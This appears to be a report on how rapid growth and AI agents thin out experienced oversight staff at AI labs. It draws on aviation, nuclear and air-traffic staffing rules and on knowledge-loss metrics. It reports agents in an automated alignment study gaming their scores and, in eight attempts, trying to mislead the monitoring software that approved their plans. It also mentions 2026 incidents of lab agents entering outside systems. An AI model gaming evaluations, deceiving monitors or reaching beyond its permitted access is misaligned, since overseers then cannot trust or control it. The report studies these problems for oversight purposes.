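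Newcomers at a lab have months to learn and colleagues who correct them, so we can't infer from a 17% lower quiz score how much longer they would take to become veterans. But even a modest delay would be harmful, since extending ramp-up from 12 months to 18 eliminated oversight capacity in the fast-growing firm.

The best account of how this works inside a lab is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work. One person said they now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to them with questions less often, but thought those colleagues got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together.

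When newcomers ask fewer questions, veterans spend less time mentoring, but they also have fewer chances to notice what newcomers have misunderstood and to tell them things they did not think to ask about. If the newcomer with the misread hacking tests had asked Claude to check her statistics, it would probably have confirmed them. It might also have mentioned the fault from two models earlier, but only if someone had written that fault down. One Anthropic employee, who knew a great deal about their team's code that Claude did not know by default, called this the "cold start problem".

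Several people feared losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well requires the ability to check its code, which people may lose if they leave the coding to Claude. One engineer worried much more about supervising AI than about their own skill set. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer. Someone inexperienced might have accepted it. Some staff occasionally solved problems without Claude to stay in practice. Others were less concerned, including one who admitted to getting rusty but expected to recover the skills if needed.

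The survey collected opinions, not test results. Replies were not anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude were probably more likely to answer. The survey also dates from a time when more than half of the respondents could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work. As models improve, people may make fewer corrections and so get less practice, but each task may also be less likely to contain a mistake.

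### How much review AI can do

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer, also a version of Claude, now reads every proposed change before it can enter the shared code. When the company tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the website for its chatbot. The engineers and checks of the time had missed those bugs.

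Catching a third of serious bugs is a small gain compared with the growth in code. If serious bugs rose in proportion to the code, it would offset only a 1.5-fold increase. Bugs may not rise that fast, since many Anthropic staff thought by June that Claude's code was about as good as their own. But the company gives no figure for false alarms, which also take up reviewers' time. When one version of a model reviews code written by another, both may also miss the same problems.

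Agents can also save expert time on incidents. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and a little background. In about two hours, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting and confirmed a fix. The work would otherwise fall to someone who knew the system well, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

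The best evidence that AI can take over safety research comes from a study of faults that researchers already know how to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten such faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour, and received its scores on several benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw.

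For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from earlier attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their performance, and they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

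In a test closer to a lab's real work, Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72%.

Agents like these could free researchers from much of the work of inventing and testing methods. But Chen and colleagues had to choose the faults, validate the benchmarks and set rules that made cheating difficult. Even so, monitoring software caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the software that approved its plans. The study reported no methods from these 39 attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to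 avoid detection could do more damage.

They also limit their conclusions to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the important research in alignment can't be measured this way. An agent's results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and the lab would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

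### Tasks that are cheap to check

The disagreement is largely about which tasks people can check quickly. Suppose an agent does a task that would take an engineer ten hours. If a veteran can check the work in 15 minutes, she can review 160 such tasks in a 40-hour week. If checking takes five hours, she can review eight. Agents multiply the work she can oversee in the first case, but mostly add to her queue in the second.

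Anthropic's engineers already seem to choose tasks on this basis. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Making software run faster is one such task, because anyone can confirm the result with a timer and a set of correctness tests. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made a small training program run about 52 times as fast in a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same program run four times as fast.

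| Task | Cheap check | What still needs a veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training software | Time it and run the correctness tests | Deciding whether the tests cover rare conditions |
| Fixing a crash | Reproduce the crash and confirm that it stops | Noticing that the fix disables a safeguard |
| Reducing a known fault in a model | Run benchmarks, including one the agent has not seen | Deciding whether the benchmarks measure the real danger |
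| Explaining a surprising test score | Recalculate the statistics | Suspecting that the test itself failed |
| Approving a release | Confirm that every required test has a result | Deciding whether the remaining defects are acceptable |

Veterans can make some work easier to review by writing automatic checks for faults they already know, such as unreadable commands in the hacking tests. With so much more code to review, this may be a better use of their time than reading another few hundred lines.

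AI may also take over some of the judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model suggested a better step than the researcher did in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, and used Claude to judge the answers, this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers overall. But the improvement suggests that a lab should not assume the work in the last column of the table will always need people.

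For now, expertise still matters even when agents do the work. Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, and concluded that agents do better work when the person directing them understands the subject.

The tasks that are easiest to check, such as fixing a small bug or tracing a crash, are often the ones newcomers used to learn from. If agents do all of them, veterans save time in the short term, but fewer people may learn enough to replace them. A lab could keep some of these tasks for newcomers and have them explain their solutions to a veteran before comparing them with an agent's. The work would take longer, but the veteran would find out what each newcomer could safely review alone.

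## Reserving experienced people for oversight

When a lab is short of experienced people, it tends to assign them first to work with a deadline. A product launch has a date and a manager who will complain if it slips, while a review can be shortened if nobody has time for it. Some industries prevent this by fixing in advance how much experience a task requires. They set a minimum number of qualified people for each shift, forbid pairing two beginners, or require people to pass an examination before working alone. An organisation can also reserve a fixed share of its staff for one function, or tie its hiring to the number of people who can train recruits.

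### Pairing rules for airline pilots

Even an experienced pilot has to get used to an unfamiliar type of aircraft. In 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration introduced limits on crew pairing. Under the regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.438*, at least one of the two pilots must have 75 hours of airline experience in the type of aircraft they are flying, which is about a month's work for a full-time pilot.

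The regulation also requires the captain to make every take-off and landing at certain difficult airports, and at any airport in poor conditions, until a new first officer has flown 100 hours as second in command in that type of aircraft. Poor conditions include visibility of three-quarters of a mile or less, a crosswind above 15 knots, reported windshear, and snow or slush that could affect the aircraft. The captain may also apply the restriction in any other condition she thinks calls for it. The restriction doesn't apply if the captain is a suitably qualified check pilot, who assesses other pilots.

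Both limits count only hours in one type of aircraft, so a captain with twenty years on other types starts from zero. A lab could treat its recruits the same way. It might let a newcomer approve routine test results but require a veteran whenever one score falls while all the others rise, which would have caught the misread hacking tests. However, someone has to think of each condition in advance. The captain can deal with conditions nobody listed because she is in the cockpit, but a newcomer reviewing alone may not recognise that anything is unusual.

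The short qualifying period makes the pairing rule practical. In the fast-growing firm from the capacity model, where ramp-up takes a year, 44% of randomly chosen pairs would be two newcomers. If the firm banned such pairs, its 1,780 veterans could accompany only about half of its 3,520 newcomers. If ramp-up took a month, fewer than 1% of random pairs would break the ban.

If an airline applies, the FAA can waive the 75-hour requirement for a new airline that has no qualified pilots, or for an established one that is adding an unfamiliar aircraft type or opening a new base. An AI lab with a similar rule might constantly need the equivalent of the exception for unfamiliar aircraft, because it introduces a new model every few months.

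The FAA said it adopted the rule because accidents had made the changes necessary. This does not show how many accidents the rule has prevented.

### Licensed operators at nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must have a minimum number of licensed operators and senior operators on shift at all times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants, published this requirement in July 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The minimum accounts for emergencies as well as normal operation.

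The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines an operator as someone who holds an individual licence to manipulate a plant's controls. Applicants must show that they know the plant's emergency plan, including any responsibility they would have for deciding whether to activate it, according to a copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. They must also show that they can work as part of the control-room team. Much of this knowledge is specific to the plant, and the regulations define a type of simulator that models one plant's systems and lets trainees use that plant's procedures.

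A lab could build something similar from its own history. Candidates might receive the records of twenty past test runs, some of them faulty, and decide which results to trust. This would be a better measure of whether they can spot known faults than a year's tenure, although it could not test them on faults that nobody has met yet.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. A lab that wanted two veterans on duty at all times, with the authority to stop a training run or shut down its agents, would need at least nine veterans. A typical twelve-person team in the fast-growing firm has only four, so several teams would have to share the duty, and their veterans would sometimes be responsible for systems they know less well.

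A plant manager who is short of operators cannot legally put a capable but unlicensed engineer at the controls. This rule protects minimum staffing from commercial pressure, but it is rigid. In its guidance on exemptions, the NRC expects automation and new reactor designs to change crew sizes and roles. A company can therefore request an exemption if its staffing plan and supporting analyses justify a different crew.

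Rules for newer reactors, in the eCFR, also rely on staffing plans. A plan has to explain how the plant will staff both its operations and support work such as maintenance and radiation protection, and parts of the plan need supporting analyses of how people work with the equipment. Labs could probably adapt this approach more easily than a fixed crew size. A lab would list the decisions that need a veteran, estimate how many veterans it needs to cover them, and test the estimate in exercises. Someone outside the lab would need to review the plan, because the lab could write it to fit the staff it already had.

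### Trainees in air traffic control

Air traffic control has much the same problem as a lab, because new controllers have to learn the particular facility where they will work. In the 2000s the FAA estimated that trainees could make up to 35% of a facility's controllers without disrupting operations or training. Above that, a facility would have more trainees than it had the capacity to train, and they would take much longer to qualify.

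By December 2007, trainees made up more than 35% of air traffic controllers at 70 facilities, over a fifth of all facilities, up from 22 facilities in April 2004. The 35% figure was a planning estimate, and the FAA intended to increase the national share of trainees from about 25% to more than 30%. The national share was then close to its 40-year average of 26%, though it had ranged from 15% to 50% over that period, according to the FAA (2012). Similarly, an AI lab that limited the share of newcomers only across the whole company could overlook teams where they were concentrated.

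The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports about 11,000 certified controllers and 4,000 in training in April 2026, so trainees made up 27% of the total. About 1,000 of the trainees had been certified at another facility and had to qualify again after moving. The FAA wants to limit some of these moves because each one can create training work elsewhere.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired 2,028 trainees and lost 1,460 people, and its controller workforce grew by 4%. Even at that pace, the FAA calls training capacity the main constraint on growth. Its previous *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan* matched hiring to the capacity of its academy, where the number of instructors set a practical limit. By comparison, Anthropic's headcount has been growing by well over 100% a year.

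The controller figures are also a rough check on the tenure formula. With growth of 4%, yearly losses of 10% and a training period of two to three years, the formula predicts that between 66% and 76% of controllers will be certified. At the end of the fiscal year, 72% were. The match may be partly luck, since the FAA's hiring has been irregular and many of the losses were trainees who failed.

A staffing requirement can overwork the few people qualified to meet it. When a facility has too few air traffic controllers, the FAA can reduce flights or impose overtime. The FAA says overtime between 2023 and 2025 far exceeded any reasonable level, and warns that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout and makes people leave. If a lab required two experienced people for every release decision without limiting the number of releases, it could exhaust the same few people.

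The organisation that has to meet a target may also lower it. AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* reports that in 2026 the FAA replaced its target of 14,633 controllers with one of 12,563. The apparent shortage of certified controllers fell from about 3,600 to 1,600 without anyone completing their training. The FAA lowered the target because it had revised its estimate of how much of their time controllers are available for duty, following a review by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. But the controllers' union says it was left out, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether such a revision is more accurate or just more convenient.

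### Tying a lab's hiring to its veterans

The capacity model makes it possible to calculate a hiring limit. Suppose a lab wants veterans to keep at least a share r of their working time for oversight and other expert work. If each newcomer takes up a share m of one veteran's time, then

newcomers ≤ veterans × (1 − r) / m

The table is for the case where m is 0.25, ramp-up takes a year and the exit rate is 0.10. The last column gives the fastest steady growth that would keep the lab within the limit.

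| Veteran time reserved | Maximum newcomers per veteran | Veteran share of staff | Maximum yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% | 171% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 45% | 99% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 56% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 71% | 27% |

A lab that reserved 70% of its veterans' time could therefore still double in size every year. If it instead adopted the FAA's old limit of 35% trainees, it could grow by up to 39% a year.

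The fast-growing firm has almost two newcomers per veteran. To reach the 70% target, it would have to stop hiring for a little over three months while enough of its newcomers finished ramping up. Many companies could pause that long, but a lab might lose candidates to rivals still making offers.

The limit is easy to evade. A manager who wants more recruits can count newcomers as veterans too early, or claim that each newcomer takes up only a tenth of a veteran's time. Somebody who does not benefit from the hiring should decide who counts as a veteran. The lab should also apply the limit to each team, since veterans in one team can do little to train newcomers in another.

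### What makes such rules enforceable

An inspector can compare a pilot's recorded hours with the required 75, or ask to see an operator's licence. The airline and the nuclear plant also each answer to a regulator that can refuse an exemption. The 35% estimate for trainees was just as easy to check, but facilities could exceed it and keep operating.

Labs have no unit of experience comparable to a flying hour. A year's tenure may include several serious incidents or none, and a hundred code reviews may all concern trivial changes. The field also has no agreed examination for people who interpret dangerous-capability tests or approve releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), part of the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, expected some security tests to involve experts who were "industry-renowned" and had won recognition in competitions.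 Those are reasonable signs of general skill but weak evidence that someone understands Anthropic's own systems.

Reviewing code also changes faster than flying. An aircraft type may stay in service for decades, so 75 hours of experience in it remain useful. But two years of reviewing code written by people may be poor preparation for reviewing thousands of changes written by agents. A lab that certified its reviewers would have to retest them often, and the veterans who wrote and marked the tests would have less time for reviewing.

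A lab could now require certification for tasks that are stable enough to specify and rehearse, such as granting access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or shutting down a group of agents. It could leave harder judgements to named veterans until it has a worthwhile test for them.

### Anthropic's share of staff for security

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic expected its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against the theft of model weights, to require "roughly 5-10% of employees" for security and related work. It put the standard into effect the same month, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

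This share would have meant between 47 and 94 people at the end of 2024, and between 265 and 530 by September 2026. A percentage keeps a function growing with the company, but it does not ensure that the function has experienced staff. If security staff in the fast-growing firm had the same mix of tenure as the rest of the company, only a third of them would be veterans. The phrase "security-adjacent" is also open to interpretation, and a company might reach the percentage temporarily by reassigning product engineers, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

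The figure was an expectation rather than a minimum, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, omits it. Instead, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic rewrote the whole policy for version 3, partly because it had found fixed lists of future controls too rigid. It says it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, so dropping the percentage does not mean that it cut its security staff. But employees and outsiders can no longer compare the size of the security team with a published figure.

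Anthropic's policy has sometimes specified what to check but not who is qualified to check it. Version 2.2 required staff to confirm that test results reflected the model's abilities rather than problems with the test's design. The newcomer in the example unknowingly broke that requirement. Version 3.4 leaves risk assessments to "internal subject matter experts" but sets no minimum experience. It also requires Anthropic to show complete risk reports to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns, but they could all be recent hires.

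A lab can also protect reviewers' time by scheduling fewer reviews. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, with an earlier assessment if a model's effective computing power rose fourfold. Its teams had found that the shorter interval left too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. The previous round had also finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The longer interval gives reviewers more time for each assessment, but a dangerous new ability could go unexamined for longer.

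### Staffing in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause large-scale harm, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, so they need evaluators long after they release a model.

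ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code requires companies to give the people who manage these risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety manager could cite this requirement in a budget dispute. But unlike the airline and reactor rules, it does not set a number of staff or a level of experience, so a company could supply three veterans or thirty recent hires.

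The code is more specific about outside evaluators. The final version kept independent evaluation mandatory, although an earlier proposal would have removed it, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions: a company can skip outside evaluation if it shows its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or if it cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

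The second exemption weakens the requirement just when qualified people are scarce. Without it, a company might have to delay a model because every competent evaluator was busy, or appoint an incompetent one to satisfy the rule. A better compromise might require the company to search for a set period, publish what it offered, and arrange the evaluation as soon as a qualified evaluator became available.

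### Staffing and the 2026 incidents

Minimum-experience rules would be easier to justify if inexperienced staff had caused the 2026 incidents in which labs' agents entered outside systems, but Anthropic's account of its three incidents does not establish this. Experienced staff could also have connected the test environment wrongly and done only a limited review of transcripts.

Anthropic reported a shortage of reviewers for its training environments, the closest thing to a staffing problem in its account, but did not give it as a cause of the incidents. A pairing rule would also not have helped with transcripts that nobody was assigned to read. To cover those, a lab would need to require a minimum amount of review as well as minimum qualifications for reviewers.

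### Outside evaluators and the same experts

Outside evaluators can question assumptions that everyone inside a lab shares, and their careers do not depend on its managers. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its risk reports need significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and should know how such tests can mislead. Neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

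Few people are likely to meet all these conditions. Former employees know the most about Anthropic's tests, but many still hold its shares, and the restrictions on selling run into 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for this kind of review. For now, it must obtain a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information.

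Anthropic plans to publish a report every three to six months and will ask reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving one. If four experts spent a month on each report, quarterly reviews at five labs would take 80 months of expert work a year. That is the work of fewer than seven full-time people, whom the field could probably supply.

Keeping evaluators inside the labs all year would require many more of them, 50 if each of the five labs hosted ten. Organisations that wanted evaluators with recent experience would recruit many of them from the labs, and each departure could leave a test team without anyone who understood its software.

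Even a brilliant outside evaluator starts out unfamiliar with the lab's systems. If each of the ten took up as much veteran time as an ordinary recruit, together they would occupy two and a half veterans. An evaluator who moved between labs would see a wider range of faults, as a central reviewer does within one company. But Anthropic's rules would bar her from disclosing confidential information, so she might recognise a fault from another lab and not be free to explain how she knew about it.

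Outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports can disagree publicly, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. A lab that replaced its experienced reviewers with outsiders would gain independence but could lose people with the authority to stop a release. It would be safer for outsiders to check a sample of decisions that the lab's veterans had already reviewed, including some in which the veterans found nothing wrong.

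## Measuring the dilution of experience

A lab that limits its number of newcomers or reserves veterans' time for oversight needs to count both groups. It can make a rough count from start dates, team lists and approval records, which most employers already keep. It is harder to find out whether the people counted as experienced can do the work, and how much of that work depends on a single person.

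### Eight staffing measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Median tenure | The tenure that half the staff exceed | Start dates |
| Share under one year | Staff with less than a year's tenure ÷ all staff | Start dates |
| Newcomers per veteran | Staff still ramping up ÷ staff who have finished | Start dates, ramp-up time |
| Teams short of veterans | Teams with fewer than two veterans ÷ all teams | Start dates, ramp-up time, team lists |
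| Veteran approvals | Release approvals that a veteran signed ÷ all release approvals | Start dates, ramp-up time, approval records |
| Review hours per unit of work | Hours of human review ÷ amount of work, such as 1,000 code changes | Time records, change records |
| Time to independent work | Time until half of a group of hires work unsupervised | Start dates, managers' sign-offs |
| Exits by tenure and role | People who left a group in a year ÷ the group's average size | Start and leaving dates, job records |

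Median tenure needs the least data, but it treats all years at a lab as equal. An engineer who joins the safety team after four years on payment software can raise that team's median on her first day. The share of staff with less than one year of tenure can change suddenly. If a lab of 60 long-serving people hired 40 more on the same day and then nobody else, the share would stay at 40% for a year, then fall to zero overnight.

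Newcomers per veteran is more useful for planning, because the capacity model converts it directly into how much time veterans have left. But a lab can lower the ratio by shortening its official ramp-up time. If the fast-growing firm called people veterans after six months instead of twelve, its ratio would drop from 1.97 to 0.72 without anyone gaining experience. A lab can just as easily lower the share of teams with fewer than two veterans by merging two six-person teams that have one veteran each, even though the number of veterans stays the same.

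A veteran's signature on a release approval is evidence that she took part, but she may not have read the test results. Review hours per unit of work are also hard to interpret. They could fall because reviewers are rushing, or because automatic checks now remove the easy errors before anyone reads the code. They could rise because newcomers, who might need three hours for what a veteran does in one, now do the reviewing. A lab should therefore calculate review hours separately for its riskiest work and for reviewers of different tenure. Few people log their hours accurately, so it may be more practical to measure the share of changes with a written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues took from existing records.

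A fast-growing lab can easily underestimate how long new hires take to start working independently. Suppose ten people join on the same day, and three of them start working independently after three, four and five months. At six months, the median for those three is four months. But the other seven are still learning, so the median for the whole group must be more than six. To measure that median, the lab has to wait until half the group is working independently, and it should count people who left before reaching that point as part of the group.

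Exit rates by tenure and role can show losses that a company-wide rate hides, but the groups are often tiny. If one of the four people who understand a lab's test software resigns, that group's exit rate is about 25% for the year and may be zero for the next three years. An engineer who moves from the test team to a product team doesn't count as an exit, though the test team has lost most of her time.

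### A team of twelve that doubles

An invented team of twelve tests models and approves releases, working in three groups of four. Its members have been at the lab for 2, 5, 9, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30, 36, 42, 48 and 60 months. Over the next six months, the team hires two people at the start of each month and nobody leaves. Newcomers take a year to become fully productive. For each date, the table shows approvals from the previous six months.

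| Measure | Before | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Median tenure | 24 months | 7 months |
| Share under one year | 25% | 58% |
| Newcomers per veteran | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Groups with fewer than two veterans | 0 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| Release approvals that a veteran signed | 18 of 20 | 28 of 40 |

All five measures get worse, even though the number of veterans rises from nine to ten. If each newcomer takes up a quarter of a veteran's time, the veterans' combined free time falls from the equivalent of 8.25 full-time people to 6.5. They also have twice as many releases to review, so the time available for each one falls by about 60%.

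If the team then hires nobody and loses nobody for a year, all 24 members will be veterans, compared with nine before. But their median tenure will be 19 months, shorter than the original team's 24 months, so a manager who looked only at median tenure would think the team was weaker than when it started.

### One approver in an experienced team

Overestimating a team's experience is more dangerous than underestimating it. In another hypothetical team of twelve, median tenure is 30 months, only one person is a newcomer, and a veteran signed all 24 release approvals last year. But the same woman signed them all, and the other ten veterans, who build test software and run experiments, have never had to decide whether a defect should stop a launch.

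If she resigned, median tenure would hardly change, but the team would have nobody who had approved a release. The lab could have noticed this risk by counting the people who approved at least three releases during the year. It could reduce the risk by having a colleague decide on every third release while she checks his reasoning.

### The truck factor

Software developers measure this kind of dependence by the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. The worry dates back to at least 1994, when a US government employee posted a fictitious report on a mailing list that Guido van Rossum, creator of the programming language Python, had died. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on one man.

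Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out a way to calculate the number from a project's history. For each file, they give every developer an authorship score:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes they made to it, and A is the number of changes other people made. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana creates a file and Ben later works on it. If each makes 10 changes, Ana scores 5.26 and Ben scores 4.16, so both are authors. If Ben makes 30 changes to Ana's 10, he scores 7.44 and she scores 4.93, so only Ben is an author.

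The method then removes developers one at a time, starting with whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor. If one engineer is the only author of 60 files out of 100, the truck factor is one.

Avelino and colleagues applied this to 133 popular projects on GitHub. In 34% of them the truck factor was one, and in another 31% it was two. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are included. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 250 until they excluded its thousands of short installation recipes, which reduced it to two.

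They then asked the developers. Among projects that gave a clear answer, 84% at least partly agreed with the list of main authors, but only 53% agreed that losing those people would cause trouble. Most of the others said somebody else could take over. Two projects had already lost their only key author and carried on, one of them after a period when problems went unresolved. A third project was almost inactive.

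Open-source projects can recruit a successor from thousands of users, but nobody outside a lab has practised approving its releases. A truck factor for oversight should therefore cover decisions instead of files. A lab would list the decisions that need a veteran, record who is qualified to make each one, and work out how few departures would leave more than half of the decisions with nobody qualified to make them. That threshold may be too lenient, because losing the only person who can safely shut down a group of agents would be serious by itself.

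### Knowledge at risk

The truck factor assumes that the most important people all leave at once. In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2016), Rigby and colleagues instead estimated how much knowledge a project loses in an unusually bad quarter. They adapted value at risk, a measure banks use for losses they expect to exceed only rarely.

The method, which Nassif and Robillard explain in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, attributes every line of code to the last person who changed it. A developer counts as having left after their final change if at least a year has passed since. A file counts as abandoned once at least 90% of its lines are attributed to people who have left. Counting the newly abandoned files in each quarter gives a distribution of losses. Knowledge at risk is the loss that only the worst 5% of quarters exceed, and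 the expected shortfall is the average loss in those quarters.

| Files abandoned per quarter | Avaya project | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 130 | 132 |
| Mean | 209 | 194 |
| Knowledge at risk | 642 | 444 |
| Expected shortfall | 797 | 709 |

In both projects, the average loss in the worst quarters was more than three and a half times the overall average, so a manager who planned for an ordinary quarter would be badly prepared for one of these. But Rigby and colleagues had only 8 quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chrome, and 5% of 17 quarters is less than one full quarter. The last two rows therefore depend on the smooth curve they fitted to the data.

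Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chrome. The expected shortfall ranged from 1.9 to 11.4 times the mean, so the long tail seems real, though its size varies a lot. In seven of the projects, at least a quarter of abandoned files stayed abandoned for two years or more.

When Rigby and colleagues simulated random departures, the losses were usually larger than the real ones, perhaps because the most involved developers are less likely to leave. That may not be true of a lab whose earliest employees have just become rich. They also tried to identify a successor for each person who left. Their method picked the right one 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome, and they estimate that successors could reduce the risk of loss by as much as 15%.

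*It Will Never Work in Theory* expresses reservations about using file changes to measure knowledge but offers no better measure. The problem is worse for oversight, because the data omit people who review a lot of code but write none, and the method counts a developer who becomes a full-time reviewer as having left. And since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, the person whose name is on a change there may never have understood it.

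Asking people can fill part of this gap. *Strategies for Preventing a Knowledge-Loss Crisis*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when Delta Air Lines cut 11,000 jobs after 11 September 2001, it tried to identify high performers, people with few backups, and employees whom others turned to in a crisis. Delta had lost many experienced mechanics in the 1990s, and those who remained worked less efficiently. A lab could ask each engineer whom they would call first if a training run failed at night. If half of them gave the same name, the lab would have found a dependence on that person that its code records might not show.

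### The nuclear industry's risk score

Nuclear plants often know years in advance when an expert will retire. The IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (2017), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a score that uses this information:

total risk = attrition factor × position factor

Both factors run from 1 to 5. The attrition factor is 5 if the plant expects the person to leave this year or next, and 1 if it expects them to stay for at least another five years or so. The position factor is 5 if the person's knowledge is critical, unique and undocumented, a replacement would need three to five years of training and experience, and nobody is ready to take over. It is 1 if the plant can easily hire someone with the same skills.

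A total of 20 to 25 requires immediate action, such as having a successor work alongside the expert. A total below 10 requires only that managers recognise what the job involves and decide whether they will need a replacement. The South African power company Eskom uses the same two factors in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024).

An AI lab would struggle to estimate the attrition factor, because even a 30-year-old engineer could resign next week. Someone with irreplaceable knowledge (a position factor of 5) and no known plan to leave (an attrition factor of 1) would score only 5 × 1 = 5, in the lowest band. The IAEA therefore recommends a plan to retain the knowledge of everyone whose position factor is 5, whatever their total score. Labs should probably do the same and rely mostly on the position factor. The date when a large share grant finishes vesting might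 help them decide whom to start with.

Managers assign the position factor, and the IAEA warns that they tend to give high ratings to their best performers. An excellent engineer may be easier to replace than a mediocre one who is the only person who understands an old system. The IAEA therefore wants managers to review the ratings together.

It also describes a table of which employees can do which jobs. In its example, a unit needs two people who understand licensing and has three, but two of them are about to move. A lab could make a similar table for tasks such as interpreting hacking tests. The IAEA says its method has proved useful at a number of plants. But it suggests judging success by whether staff complete more than 80% of the plans, and a plant could do that without a successor learning very much. For *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, Robillard interviewed 27 developers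 and managers at three companies and concluded that ways of limiting knowledge loss have to suit the organisation.

### Predicting faults in Windows Vista

Measures of staffing are more useful if they predict failures. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tested whether such measures did so for Microsoft's Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code. For each of its 3,404 binaries (compiled program files), they calculated eight organisational measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those engineers had since left Microsoft, how often people edited it, and how widely the work was spread across the company.

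They used the measures to predict which binaries would fail unusually often in the six months after release. Of the binaries their model marked as failure-prone, 86% really were, and it identified 84% of all the failure-prone ones. For a model based on how much the code had changed, these figures were 79% and 80%. Models based on the code's complexity, its links to other code, test coverage or earlier bugs identified between 54% and 70% of the failure-prone binaries.

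This is good evidence that a company can learn something about quality from how it organises people. It is weaker evidence about experience, because none of the eight measures was tenure and only one, the number of former engineers, concerned departures. All eight improved the prediction, but Nagappan and colleagues did not isolate how much the number of former engineers contributed. Some parts of Windows may also attract more engineers and fail more often because they are difficult. The approach needs an organisation with at least about 30 engineers and three levels of management.

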